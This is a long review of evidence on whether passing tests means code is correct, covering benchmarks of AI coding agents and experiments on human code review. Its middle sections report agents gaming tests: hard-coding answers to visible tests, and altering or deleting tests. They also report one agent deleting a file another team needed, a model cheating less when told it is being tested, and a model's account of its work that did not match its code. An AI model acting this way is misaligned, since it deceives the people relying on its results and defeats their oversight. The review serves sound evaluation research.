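Few feature requests say that a program must not let strangers read its files, though nearly every user expects this. Because such requirements are usually unwritten, they are easy to leave out of both the code and the tests. The program can then pass its tests and still contain a vulnerability, a defect that an attacker can exploit.

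Ordinary tests mostly check that a program handles reasonable input correctly, while many attacks use input that the program should refuse. *When Talk Isn't Code* (2026) describes three programs, written by the model Kimi-2.6, that reassemble fragmented network messages. All three passed the full public test suite, which checked that proper messages were reassembled correctly but never required the programs to refuse input. Yet 22 of 25 conclusive attacks on them succeeded. The programs sorted the fragments and joined them without checking for overlaps, although the model's instructions listed the rule about overlaps.

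Other vulnerabilities do not change the output, so a test that only compares results would miss them. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes one that an agent wrote when asked to implement Django's password check. When an account has no usable password, the secure version performs a dummy calculation so that the response takes about as long as usual. The agent's version correctly returned "no", but did so immediately. This was measurably faster than the response for a user name that did not exist, so an attacker could find out which user names were real.

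Zhao and colleagues built a benchmark called SusVibes from 186 features in open-source Python projects. A human developer had first implemented each feature with a vulnerability, which the project later fixed. The researchers removed the feature and asked agents to rewrite it from a description that did not mention security. The agent with the highest functional score, which used Claude 4 Sonnet, passed the functional tests on 57.0 percent of the tasks. It passed both the functional and security tests on only 11.8 percent, so 79.3 percent of its working solutions were insecure. When the researchers named the type of weakness to avoid, the share of solutions that were both working and secure rose to 15.1 percent.

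Two other benchmarks point the same way:

- Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *SecureVibeBench*, went back to the moment when human developers had introduced 105 memory-related vulnerabilities in C and C++ projects, and gave agents the same assignments. The best agent wrote correct code in 46.7 percent of cases and code that was both correct and secure in 23.8 percent, so about half of its correct solutions failed a security check. A few may have failed unfairly. The researchers also excluded patches that triggered a new warning from a scanning tool, and when they examined 120 flagged programs by hand, about half were false alarms.
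- Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, tested six newer models on 450 tasks that they derived from 150 known vulnerabilities. The models passed the functional tests on 73.6 to 91.3 percent of the tasks. Claude Fable 5 did best on both sets of tests together, with 25.1 percent. For every model, at least 65 percent of the working solutions were insecure.

The newer models' functional scores are much higher than those on SusVibes, but their combined scores remain low, so the problem did not disappear with the 2025 models. Because the benchmarks contain different tasks, this comparison does not prove that security has improved more slowly than functionality.

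All three benchmarks select tasks as Foresight-SWE does. Zhao and colleagues kept a task only if the vulnerable human version passed the functional tests and failed the security tests, so they knew beforehand that the functional tests could not detect the vulnerability. This is a good way to study what such tests miss, but it provides little evidence of how often ordinary code is insecure.

### AI-written Linux utilities

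Shafique and colleagues obtained a much more favourable result when they started from programs that people had used and corrected for a long time. They had Claude Code write new versions of ten Linux utilities in C from the manuals, without access to the original source code. They then fuzzed the original and new versions and traced each crash or hang to its cause, so that a defect that many inputs triggered counted once.

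| Distinct failures | Human versions | AI versions |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes | 15 | 2 |
| Hangs | 4 | 3 |
| Total | 19 | 5 |

Many of the crashes in the human versions came from memory errors. In the human version of `less`, which displays text files, one line of code read past the end of an array that the AI version did not have. Both crashes in the AI versions occurred in older libraries that the human versions also use.

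Hangs made up three of the five failures in the AI-written code and four of the 19 in the human versions, so Shafique and colleagues' statement that AI-written code was more likely to hang is true only as a share of failures. One of the three hangs was in `ptx`, which makes an index of the words in a text. The AI version rescanned the surrounding text for every word, so a 2.6-megabyte file without line breaks took more than ten minutes.

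The comparison is limited because fuzzing does not check whether the output is right. At least one AI version, of the file-transfer program `tnftp`, avoids a crash only because it silently discards accented letters typed at its prompt, so it never reaches a library fault that crashes the human version. The researchers also had separate agents audit the code repeatedly with debugging tools, and a person settled ambiguities in the manuals. Someone who accepts an agent's first passing patch should not expect the same reliability.

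The project also produced programs that passed all or nearly all of their tests but lacked working features. The AI version of `make`, a program that builds software from its source files, passed every test the agents had written and went through more than 20 rounds of auditing by agents. Yet at first it could build little more than a simple C program. The researchers found the gaps by using it to build the Linux kernel and 17 other software packages, and the repairs took about another week. In `less`, eleven options had no effect, although 1,217 of 1,221 tests passed. Some of the tests checked only that the program accepted an option, not that the option worked. Code can therefore crash less often than the human-written version and still lack functions described in its manual.

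### Why there is no single rate

The studies give very different answers to what looks like the same question:

| Study | Further check on passing code | Passing code that failed it | Choice of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | all the project's tests | 7.8% | resolved issues, screened for quality |
| Wang and colleagues | the same, plus comparison with the human fix | about 11%, at least | resolved issues, screened for quality |
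| Chen, Huang and colleagues | known attack and scanning tool | about 49%, best agent | human version was vulnerable |
| Wu and colleagues | security tests | 65% or more, every model | known vulnerabilities |
| Patel and colleagues | tests for a defect found later | about 76%, average | human version had the defect |
| Zhao and colleagues | security tests | 79%, agent with the best functional score | human version was vulnerable |

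Much of the spread probably comes from the choice of tasks. The four high figures are from tasks where a human developer had already made a mistake that the existing tests missed. Wang and colleagues' figures are from issues that were not selected this way, so they are a better guide to everyday bug fixes in well-tested projects. However, their 12 Python projects are not typical of all software, and the agents they tested are old.

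The error rate also depends on what counts as wrong. For the same 877 patches, it is 7.8 percent, 11 percent or as much as 31 percent, depending on how one treats behaviour that the specification neither requires nor forbids. A broader standard would raise the rate further. For example, maintainers in a study by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, judged whether they would merge passing patches, a decision that also takes style into account. Counting only crashes and hangs, as a fuzzer might, lowers the rate.

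More studies may not settle on one number. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (Gao, Tahir and colleagues, 2026) reviews 126 studies and describes the evidence as fragmented, with each study covering particular models, types of bug or uses. Access to the tests also affects the number, and a benchmark called SpecBench examines this effect.

The same model can produce very different results on the same task in different projects. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) asked agents to fill in missing code in real C and C++ projects. They used 20 pairs of tasks that differed only in whether similar code elsewhere in the project was secure. When it was insecure, the share of secure solutions was on average 35.4 percentage points lower. The new code only had to compile before the researchers attacked it, so they did not measure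 how often defective code passes tests. But the result means a rate measured in one project may be badly wrong for another, even with the same agent, request and tests.

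## What changes when the agent sees the tests or writes them?

SWE-bench hides the tests used to grade the agent's code from the agent. In ordinary work, an agent runs the project's tests, reads the error messages and revises its code until the tests pass. It often writes new tests too. This feedback usually improves the code, but it also makes a pass weaker evidence that the code is correct.

Suppose an agent writes 1,000 programs, and 600 are correct and pass their tests. Of the 400 wrong ones, 80 pass and 320 fail. Discarding the failures leaves 680 programs, of which 88 percent are correct. If the agent instead revises the 320 failures until they pass, it might repair the fault in half of them and change the code in the other half just enough to satisfy the tests, but leave it wrong. All 1,000 programs would then pass, and 760 would be correct, up from 600. But only 76 percent of the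 passing programs would be correct, and the tests would no longer flag any of the 240 wrong ones.

When an agent sees the tests or writes them, a pass can mislead in three ways:

- The agent works towards the tests and not towards their purpose. Held-out tests can expose this.
- The agent misreads the specification and writes both the code and the tests to match the misreading. Exposing this takes someone who reads the specification separately and understands it differently.
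- The agent writes correct code but tests only the behaviour it thought of. Nothing is wrong yet, but a later change can introduce a defect that the tests miss.

### Visible tests and held-out tests

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026; not the Zhao of the SusVibes benchmark) measured how far success on visible tests carries over to held-out ones. The researchers gave agents 30 large programming tasks. The smallest was a parser for JSON, a text format for data (about 1,500 lines in the researchers' reference version), and the largest was an operating system kernel (about 110,000 lines). For each task, the agent received a written specification, some starter code and visible tests, which it ran after each round of changes.

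Each visible test checks one feature. For a database, one test combines two tables, another groups rows, and a third filters the groups. A held-out test might require all three in a single query, such as one that lists the departments whose average salary exceeds some amount. The specification states that users will combine features this way, and the reference version passes both sets of tests, so the held-out tests add no new requirements. Zhao and colleagues define the "reward hacking gap" as the visible pass rate minus the held-out pass rate. A program that passes 95 percent of the visible tests and 60 percent of the held-out tests has a gap of 35 percentage points.

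Almost every combination of agent and model scored close to the maximum on the visible tests, but scores on the held-out tests varied widely. Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, scored roughly 43 to 48 points lower on the held-out tests than on the visible ones. That model dates from early 2026 and Anthropic has since replaced it, so the gaps may be different for current agents.

The gap tends to be larger for larger programs. According to the paper's summary, it grows by 28 points for every tenfold increase in code size. The detailed analysis gives 27 points and applies the figure to the 90th percentile, the level that only the worst tenth of runs exceed, so a typical run may follow a different trend. The fit is also weak, with an R² of 0.21, where 1 would mean that size predicts the gap perfectly. The pattern is clearer in the worst cases, where the gap reached 21 points among tasks under 10,000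 lines and 100 points among tasks over 25,000.

Having fewer tests per line of code may explain part of this growth. The short tasks average 5,100 lines and 53 visible tests, or one test per 96 lines, while the long tasks average 45,600 lines and 54 visible tests, or one per 844. Zhao and colleagues point out that the number of ways features can interact grows much faster than the number of tests for single features. The increase might be smaller in a project where the number of tests grew with the code.

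More tests do not always help, however. When the researchers showed agents additional tests that combined features, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 for one database task, rose by 25 points for a C compiler, and barely changed for several other programs. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the extra tests help an agent that could have built the combination but had no signal that it was missing, and do little for an agent that finds the combination too hard.

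Stronger models had smaller gaps, but none had a gap of zero. The researchers ranked the models by their scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam that is only a rough guide to programming ability. Weaker models scored nearly as well as stronger ones on the visible tests and fell behind only on the held-out tests. Someone who switches to a cheaper model could therefore get worse code without seeing any change in the visible test results.

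This seems to conflict with Iyengar's finding that wrong programs from weak models rarely pass their tests. Feedback probably explains the difference. If a weak model can see which tests fail, it can fix its gross mistakes and leave the ones the tests do not cover.

### Does a gap mean that the agent cheated?

In machine learning, "reward hacking" means raising a measured score without achieving the goal the score stands for. Zhao and colleagues write that any positive gap reflects an agent gaming the tests, but their case studies do not support so strong a claim.

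In one clear case of cheating, an agent that had to write a C compiler instead produced a program that recognised the visible tests and returned stored answers. It passed 97 percent of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the held-out ones. The search procedure kept whichever attempt scored best on the visible tests, so it selected the fake and discarded the better program.

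Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, the agent wrote each feature as separate code that could not exchange information with the other features. One database passed every visible test but only 35 percent of the held-out tests, partly because the code that grouped rows could not find columns from a second table. The paper says that this was not deliberate. A human programmer who built features one by one and ran out of time could leave the same defect.

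The gap is also a poor measure of quality. A compiler that failed every test would have a gap of zero. The compiler that the search procedure rejected had a gap of only 10 points, yet it failed 57 percent of the held-out tests. The held-out pass rate matters more to the program's users than the gap does.

The cause of the gap still matters when deciding what to do next. If the agent made an honest attempt but didn't finish, the program might only need more work. But in SpecBench, giving agents more rounds did not reliably close the gap, and in some settings the gap grew. An agent can use an extra round to complete the program or to add a fix that only satisfies one visible test.

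### Tests that no honest solution can pass

*ImpossibleBench*, a benchmark by Zhong and colleagues, avoids the ambiguity in SpecBench's gap. As Sion and April describe it, the tests in each task contradict the specification, so any agent that passes has taken a shortcut. For the archive's catalogue, the specification might say that 1900 was not a leap year while a test required that it was. However capable the agent is, it can pass only by writing code that violates the specification or by interfering with the test. Zhong and colleagues found that agents frequently changed or circumvented the tests, and some deleted them.

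Even here, a pass doesn't show why the agent did it. In real projects, written descriptions go out of date, and an agent might reasonably treat a test as the more recent statement of what people want. The person relying on the result still needs to know that the test and the description conflict, which they can't learn from a passing result alone.

More recent figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for security and safety. For each of 20 models, it gives the share of runs in which the agent cheated on an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. Some rates in the table come directly from the tracker, and the rest are tracker figures reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

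| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

These rates include cheating on code tests, but Gray Swan also counts cases where an agent reaches its goal in a way that defeats the purpose or crosses a boundary it should respect. In one scenario Faisal describes, an agent had to free up space in shared storage and deleted a file that another team was still using. The rates are also very uncertain. The range for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2 to 7.8 percent, so small differences between models mean little, but the difference between 1 percent and 50 percent is far too large to be chance.

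A low rate of shortcuts in a test may not hold in ordinary use, because a model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task in which models often used a shortcut and added a sentence identifying it as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's shortcut rate fell from 34 to 7 percent, while its predecessor's fell only from 57 to 53 percent. peralice describes these results, which come from a single task, as very tentative.

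On peralice's unfinished benchmark, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10 percent of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30 percent, whereas Gray Swan measured the same rate for both models. The choice of scenarios therefore affects even the ranking. peralice also almost dismissed the Fable 5.2 runs that an automatic grader had flagged, because the model's descriptions of its solutions sounded honest, but the code used different numbers from those the model had described. An agent's summary of its own work is therefore not a safe substitute for reading or testing the code.

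### One misreading in both the code and the tests

Even without taking shortcuts, an agent can write a misleading test that passes. Suppose the archive asks for a rule that each reader may order up to five boxes a day. The staff mean a calendar day, but the agent takes "a day" to mean any 24-hour period. It writes the code that way and adds a test in which a reader orders five boxes on Monday afternoon and a sixth on Tuesday morning. The code refuses the sixth box, as the test requires, so the test passes, and the archive discovers the mistake when readers complain.

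Having someone else write the tests helps, but how much depends on how often two people, or two AI systems, misread a specification in the same way. Suppose the builder and the tester each misread 10 percent of the requirements. If their mistakes are unrelated, they both misread only 1 percent. But if half of each one's mistakes come from wording that misleads everybody, they both misread about 5 percent, so a separate tester is still useful but catches fewer of the builder's misreadings.

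In Knight and Leveson's experiment, separately written programs tended to fail on the same inputs. This is the classic evidence that the simple calculation, which assumes independent failures, is too optimistic. People can find the same parts of a problem difficult or misunderstand the same sentence. The same reasoning applies to a program and its tests, because a test exposes a misreading only if whoever wrote the test did not share it.

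Sion and April argue that AI systems add two further sources of shared errors. A second agent that reads the builder's code, explanation or tests may adopt the builder's interpretation. Even an agent that starts with only the specification may be the same model as the builder, and so tend to make the same mistakes. Sion and April therefore tested a verifier that had not seen the builder's conversation and a verifier from another company.

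### Correct code with missing tests

Sion and April's experiment used three small Python services, each with ten written requirements. The researchers wrote the service for documents and payments. Two AI models that took no further part in the experiment wrote the services for room bookings and equipment loans. The three services had 46 seeded defects in all. Each defect was a small change to a correct program, and the changed program still passed the visible tests but failed a hidden set.

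The builder, Claude Sonnet 5.5, received a specification and the visible tests. It wrote a program and its own tests, and had up to five rounds to make everything pass. A second copy of the same model then wrote tests in a fresh context. In one version of the experiment, this verifier first wrote tests from the specification without seeing the program, then read the program and added more tests, including some aimed at mutants its earlier tests had failed to kill. Sion and April repeated the procedure five times per service and ran the tests on the programs with seeded defects.

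| Who wrote the tests | Documents and payments | Room booking | Equipment loans | All defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Builder | 77.1% | 84.7% | 93.3% | 85.1% |
| Fresh verifier, without the code | 84.3% | 94.1% | 93.3% | 90.6% |
| Fresh verifier, with the code | 91.4% | 96.5% | 93.3% | 93.7% |
| Fresh verifier, both stages | 92.9% | 100.0% | 93.3% | 95.4% |
| Another company's model, both stages | 72.9% | 91.8% | 90.7% | 85.1% |

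The fresh verifier did better than the builder, but the difference comes from a few defects. Of the 46 defects, the verifier's tests detected 11 more often than the builder's did, one less often, and the other 34 equally often. If the two were equally good, a split this uneven would occur less than 1 percent of the time. In the loans service, both sets of tests found the same 14 of the 15 defects in every run.

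One defect on which they differed involved payments. If the connection fails during a payment, the customer's software may send it again. To avoid charging twice, the service gives each payment a key and ignores any payment with a repeated key. The specification tied the key to the user, which the builder implemented correctly in every run but never tested. The defective version tied the key to the login session, so a customer who logged in again before retrying could pay twice. The builder's tests missed this defect and a similar one affecting lists spread over several pages in all ten trials. The two-stage verifier caught them in six of ten.

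The experiment provides little evidence about the other two ways a pass can mislead. In all 15 runs, the builder's program passed the visible and hidden tests, so there was no sign of shortcuts and no misreading for the verifier to find. This result is much better than SpecBench's, probably because the programs were small, the specifications were precise and the model was newer. It also means the detection rates apply to seeded defects, which may be easier or harder to find than an agent's own mistakes.

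The experiment also doesn't show that the fresh context produced the whole gain. The two-stage verifier used about 126,000 tokens (the units of text that models process) on top of the builder's work, and it had feedback from surviving mutants. The builder got no comparable token allowance for extra tests, so some of the gain may come from extra effort. To separate the two effects, researchers could have the builder use the same number of additional tokens to write more tests.

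Using a verifier from another company did not improve detection. GPT-5.5, in the same two stages, detected 85.1 percent of the defects, the same share as the builder. It did worse than the Claude verifier on 13 defects and better on none. This does not show that using different models is useless, because the experiment compared only one pair and GPT-5.5 may have been worse at this task. There were also no shared misreadings, which is where a different model should help most.

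The Claude verifier was also more likely to ask about a gap in the specification when it started from the specification rather than the code. Sion and April had deliberately left five points of the documents service unspecified, such as whether an empty payment key is valid. The verifier asked about the empty key in three of five runs when it worked without the code, and in all five when it worked in two stages. Neither the builder nor the verifier that started with the code ever asked about it. Such a question can prevent a shared misreading if somebody answers it before the agent chooses an interpretation.

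The extra tests occasionally had a wrong oracle. Even if only 0.7 percent of tests are wrong, a suite of 100 has about a 50 percent chance of containing at least one wrong test. A rule that blocked any program with a failing test would have rejected the correct program in 8 of 15 runs with the two-stage verifier, even after Sion and April repaired the fault in their test software. Somebody therefore has to examine the failures, and the builder's objections can help. In one run before the repair, the builder correctly blamed the fault in the test software for the failing tests.

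Filtering tests automatically can remove the ones that reveal defects. Sion and April describe TestGen-LLM, an earlier tool at Meta, which kept an AI-written test only if it compiled, passed reliably and increased coverage. Most candidates failed at least one of these conditions. Requiring tests to pass is sensible if the aim is to notice when a later change breaks something, but it also throws out any test that fails because it has found a defect in the current code.

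### A compiler built against existing tests

In early 2026, Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini had AI agents build a complete C compiler, judged mostly by tests that other people had written. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on a shared codebase for two weeks and produced about 100,000 lines of Rust code for just under $20,000. Each agent picked a task, such as fixing a failing test, completed it, merged its change with the others' work, and picked another.

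The agents worked without supervision, so they needed the tests to work out what to do next. Carlini put most of his effort into the tests and the rest of the agents' environment, and warned that Claude would solve the wrong problem if the tests were poor. He found existing test suites for compilers, wrote scripts that built open-source programs with the new compiler, and added tests when he noticed recurring mistakes. Late in the project, new features often broke old ones, so he set up automatic checks meant to keep such changes out of the code.

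The compiler passed 99 percent of the tests in most of the suites, including the torture suite for GCC, a widely used C compiler. That suite contains more than 900 C programs for testing compilers. The agents' compiler could also build the database SQLite and a version of the Linux kernel that starts on three types of processor. Such large programs are demanding tests because thousands of lines have to work together.

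The Linux kernel also caused a problem that had not appeared with the separate tests. When the kernel failed, all 16 agents hit the same fault and overwrote each other's repairs. Carlini solved this with a form of differential testing, in which a script compiled a random selection of the kernel's files with the new compiler and the rest with GCC. If the kernel worked, the fault was not in the selected files, and if it failed, the script narrowed the selection. This let each agent work on a different fault. Some pairs of files still worked separately but failed together, much like the combined features in SpecBench.

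The tests did not secure everything that a user would expect of a compiler:

- It could build many projects but not all, and Carlini says that it cannot yet replace a real compiler.
- Its output ran less efficiently than GCC's, even with all its own optimisations on and all of GCC's off. A test that compares only results does not detect slow code.
- For one early stage of starting Linux on ordinary PC processors, the agents could not make the code small enough, so their compiler calls GCC instead. A test that checks only whether Linux starts would pass although another compiler did part of the work.
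- New features and repairs continued to break existing functions, despite the automatic checks.

Zhao and colleagues later found another weakness when they ran the finished compiler on SpecBench's tests. It passed 97.8 percent of the 46 visible tests and 83.3 percent of the 299 held-out ones. In almost all the failures, the compiler accepted programs that are not valid C, such as one that declared the same variable twice or passed three values to a function that takes two. Without an error message, a programmer who makes such a mistake may not notice it until the program misbehaves.

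The 83.3 percent probably overstates how well the compiler works, because about half of the held-out tests came from the torture suite that the agents had already used. Another 61 tests contained invalid programs, and the published figures imply that the compiler correctly rejected only about a fifth of these. The torture suite could not have revealed this weakness, however many tests it had, because it checks only that valid programs give the right results.

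Zhao and colleagues call this 14.5-point gap reward hacking too, but the agents had never seen SpecBench's tests, so they could not have been working towards them. The simpler explanation is that nobody had tested invalid programs, so the agents had little reason to work on them. The two accounts of the project also disagree. Zhao and colleagues write that a human supervised the work continuously, that the compiler has 186,000 lines and that it passes the whole torture suite. Carlini writes that the agents worked without active human intervention and that the compiler has 100,000 lines and a 99 percent pass rate. He planned to let Claude continue changing the code after publication, which may explain the differences in size and pass rate but not the disagreement about supervision.

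According to Willison (2026) in *The Claude C Compiler*, Chris Lattner, who created the compiler framework LLVM, published a review of the compiler's code and was generally impressed. Carlini thought the code was reasonable but nowhere near the standard of an expert Rust programmer. These judgments concern the code's overall quality and do not establish how many of its defects a reader would find.

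## How many defects do people find by reading code?

Since the 1970s, researchers have measured how many defects people find by reading human-written code. On average, people who read small programs found between about a third and 60 percent of the defects, but they found far fewer of some kinds of defects they weren't looking for.

### From inspections to pull requests

In *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development*, Fagan treated programming as a series of operations, each with exit criteria that the work had to meet, and inspections helped to establish whether it did. The inspectors discussed the code in a meeting, and the project sorted the errors they found by type so that it could make fewer of them later.

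Most organisations now use a lighter form of code review, as Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues explain in *Less is More* (2022). Reviewers use a tool such as GitHub's pull request page, look mainly at the changed code, and work at different times instead of meeting. This takes less effort, but it drops the structure that was meant to keep inspections reliable, and the results have become less predictable. Losing the meeting may matter less than losing the structure, because studies cited by Akinola and Osofisan in *An Empirical Comparative Study of Checklist-based and Ad Hoc Code Reading Techniques* (2009) found that individuals, more than groups, detect the defects.

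### Reading against testing

The early experiments compared code reading with manual testing. Testers chose inputs, ran the program and looked through the output for mistakes, so they could trigger a defect and still not notice it. An automated test with the right expected value fails when the output is wrong.

*Repeatable Software Engineering Experiments for Comparing Defect-Detection Techniques* (Lott and Rombach, 1996) describes a 1976 experiment in which Hetzel gave three programs of 64 to 170 statements to 39 students and professionals. The participants found fewer defects by reading the code than by testing it, even though they noticed only about half of the failures that their tests triggered.

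Myers (1978), in *A controlled experiment in program testing and code walkthroughs/inspections*, found that code reading and testing revealed similar numbers of defects, on average about a third of those known, but reading took more time per defect. The participants were 59 experienced programmers on a course for IBM employees, and the program was a text formatter of 63 statements with 15 known defects. Sixteen people tested it from the specification alone, 16 tested it with the code in front of them, and 27 read the code in teams of three, first separately and then in a meeting of up to 90 minutes. The comparison favors reading because it compares teams of three readers with single testers.

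Basili and Selby (1985), in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies*, ran a larger experiment with 42 students and 32 professionals from NASA and a software company. They used four programs of 145 to 365 lines, with 34 defects in total. Each participant used three methods, each on a different program:

- Readers had the specification and the code but could not run the program. They worked out what each small piece of code did, combined these into a description of the whole program, and compared it with the specification.
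- Specification testers could run the program but not see its code. They used the specification to choose inputs, including ones at the boundaries between different cases.
- Coverage testers saw the code and chose inputs that would run every statement. Only then did they receive the specification and check the output against it.

The researchers repeated the experiment with three groups of people. The table gives the average number of defects a participant found in one program.

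| Method | Professionals (32) | First student group (29) | Second student group (13) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 5.09 | 4.10 | 3.00 |
| Specification testing | 4.47 | 4.45 | 3.77 |
| Coverage testing | 3.25 | 3.28 | 3.08 |

Reading was the best method only for the professionals. They found roughly 60 percent of the defects by reading, 50 percent by specification testing and 39 percent by coverage testing. They also found defects faster by reading, at 3.3 an hour compared with about 1.8 for either kind of testing. This surprised the professionals, who mostly used specification testing at work and thought it was the most effective method. In the first student group, reading and specification testing did equally well and coverage testing did worse. In the second, the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

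Basili and Selby suggest that their readers did better than Hetzel's because they read differently. But Lott and Rombach describe Hetzel's readers as working in much the same way, building a description of the program from its smallest parts and comparing it with the specification. The difference may instead be due to the programs or the people. In Hetzel's results, the choice of program mattered more than the choice of method.

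The times also leave out some of the testers' work. A reader who finds a defect knows where it is, while a tester has seen only a wrong output and must still find the cause. Kamsties and Lott added the search for the cause when they extended the experiment in 1995, using small C programs in a university course.

In Basili and Selby's experiment, the testers' inputs made 68 percent of the defects visible in the output, but the testers noticed only 70 percent of those, or about 48 percent of all the defects. An automated test suite with the same inputs and correct expected results would have caught all 68 percent, more than the professionals found by reading.

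### Which defects each method found

The methods were good at finding different kinds of defects. The table gives the average share of each kind found, across all 74 participants.

| Kind of defect | Reading | Specification testing | Coverage testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interface: code relies on a wrong assumption about something outside it | 47% | 31% | 25% |
| Control: the program takes the wrong path for some input | 43% | 67% | 49% |
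| Omission: something is missing from the code | 56% | 61% | 39% |

(A defect of omission can also be an interface or control defect.)

One program with an interface defect kept a list of publications, each with a three-letter key. The program used the key "ZZZ" internally to mark the end of its input, so it ignored a real publication with that key and everything after it. A reader can see the special value in the code, but a tester would find the defect only by happening to try that key.

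By contrast, a control defect in the same program was easier to find by testing than by reading. The program was supposed to report an error when an update used an existing key for a new publication, but it overwrote the old entry. The specification describes this situation, so a tester can readily tell which input to try, while a reader has to follow the program's path through several conditions to see what happens.

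Coverage testers had trouble finding omissions because missing behaviour has no statement to run. They ran 97 percent of the statements on average, but found no omissions in 44 percent of their attempts.

These differences suggest that a reader and a tester together would find more defects than either alone. Basili and Selby did not measure how many more, because nobody used two methods on the same program. Myers tried combining people and got the best results, for both defects found and cost, from pairs who tested the program separately and then pooled their findings.

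### Differences between readers

The number of defects found varied more between individuals than between methods. Professionals in Basili and Selby's experiment found between zero and eight defects in a single program. Experience explained little of this variation. The correlation between years of experience and the number of defects found was only 0.22, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. More experienced people did tend to work faster, with a correlation of 0.41 between experience and defects found per hour.

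The professionals also overestimated their results: on average they thought they had found 75 percent of the defects, when they had found 50 percent. After code reading, their estimates correlated with their actual results (0.79), but after specification testing there was no relation between the two. A reader who feels unsure about a program has therefore probably missed more defects than usual, but feeling that one has found nearly everything is poor evidence of having done so.

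### Reviewers find what they look for

Recent experiments resemble a pull request more closely. In Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, 146 people, most of them working developers, reviewed about 140 lines of Java code for managing employees' holidays. They did not know that the study was about security. Each version of the code contained one of two seeded vulnerabilities, both caused by a failure to check what a user enters:

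- In the SQL injection version, the program copied an employee number straight into a database query. An attacker could enter text that the database would treat as part of the query, such as a condition that is always true.
- In the quantity version, the program accepted a number without checking its limits, so a user could gain by entering a negative one.

After the first review, the researchers warned the participants that the code contained a vulnerability and let them look again.

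| Result | SQL injection | Unchecked quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Found in the first review | 52 of 80 (65%) | 14 of 66 (21%) |
| Found after the warning | 13 | 7 |
| Never found | 15 (19%) | 45 (68%) |

Textbooks describe SQL injection, and many reviewers said they recognised it from experience or training. The unchecked quantity has no familiar pattern, so reviewers must think of the negative number themselves. The share of reviewers who found the SQL injection was about three times the share who found the unchecked quantity. Braz and colleagues write that reviewers were seven times more likely to find the SQL injection, but that figure is an odds ratio.

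The warning helped people who knew what to look for. Of those who had missed the SQL injection, 46 percent found it on the second attempt, and most of them said they had needed a reminder to think about security. Only 13 percent of those who had missed the unchecked quantity then found it. Eight people said they had mistaken another seeded defect, an ordinary error in a boundary case, for the vulnerability.

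Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues then tested whether instructions given in advance would help. They gave 150 people a 160-line change for registering users on a website. The change had two seeded vulnerabilities. It wrote passwords and email addresses to an error log, and it protected stored passwords with MD5, an old method that attackers can break. The researchers told everyone to assume that the code had passed all its tests, as a reviewer would after seeing a green mark on a pull request.

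| Instructions | Found the password in the log | Found the use of MD5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about security | 1 of 33 (3%) | 7 of 33 (21%) |
| Look for security problems | 19 of 41 (46%) | 25 of 41 (61%) |
| The same, with a 22-item checklist | 16 of 35 (46%) | 20 of 35 (57%) |
| The same, with a 7-item checklist | 19 of 41 (46%) | 28 of 41 (68%) |

A single instruction made a large difference. Without it, only one reviewer found the password in the log, and that person worked at a bank that warns its staff about logging such data. The checklists brought no significant further improvement, although both contained questions that pointed to the two vulnerabilities. Even with the short checklist, more than half of the reviewers missed the password.

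Part of the reason is that telling people what to look for does not give them the knowledge to recognise it. Many of those who missed the MD5 problem said they did not know enough to recognise it, like the reader in the leap-year example who has never heard of the century rule. The change contained no other intended defects, so the experiment cannot show whether people who look for security problems miss more defects of other kinds.

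In ordinary reviews, people seem to spend most of their attention on matters other than defects. At Microsoft, Bacchelli and Bird, and later Czerwonka and colleagues, found that review comments mostly concern maintainability, meaning how easy the code will be to understand and change. On the Chromium browser project, only about 1 percent of comments concerned possible security flaws, according to a study that Braz, Fregnan and colleagues cite. A low share of comments about defects could also mean that the code contained few of them, so these figures are not detection rates. They do show that a long discussion under a pull request does not by itself mean that somebody has searched the code for defects.

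### Position, size and context

Review tools usually list changed files in alphabetical order, and most reviewers start at the top. Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022), in *First Come First Served*, tested whether this makes reviewers more likely to miss defects in the last file. They gave 106 people a code change of five short Java files, with one seeded defect in the first file and another in the last. They swapped those two files for about half of the participants.

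One defect denied a discount to customers at membership level 2. According to a comment in the code, levels 2 to 4 should get 10 percent off, but the program checked for levels above 2. The defect was found by 34 of 56 people (61 percent) when the file containing it came first, and by 18 of 50 (36 percent) when the file came last.

The other defect was a missing `break`, the Java instruction that ends one case in a list of alternatives. Without it, the program calculated the shipping cost to the United Kingdom and then wrongly doubled it. When this defect was in the first file, 52 percent found it, compared with 43 percent when it was in the last, a difference that could easily be chance. Position may matter more for some defects than for others, but one experiment with two defects is not enough to identify which ones.

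Fregnan and colleagues offer two psychological explanations for the effect of file position. Attention tends to fall as people work through a sequence, and working memory, which holds information during a task, has a limited capacity. They cite an experiment by Baum and colleagues in which reviewers with more working memory were better at finding defects that involved several places in the code, though the link was weak for other defects. Time is a simpler factor, as the first file was on screen for 8.6 minutes on average and the last for 6.1. Most participants believed that position had made no difference to them.

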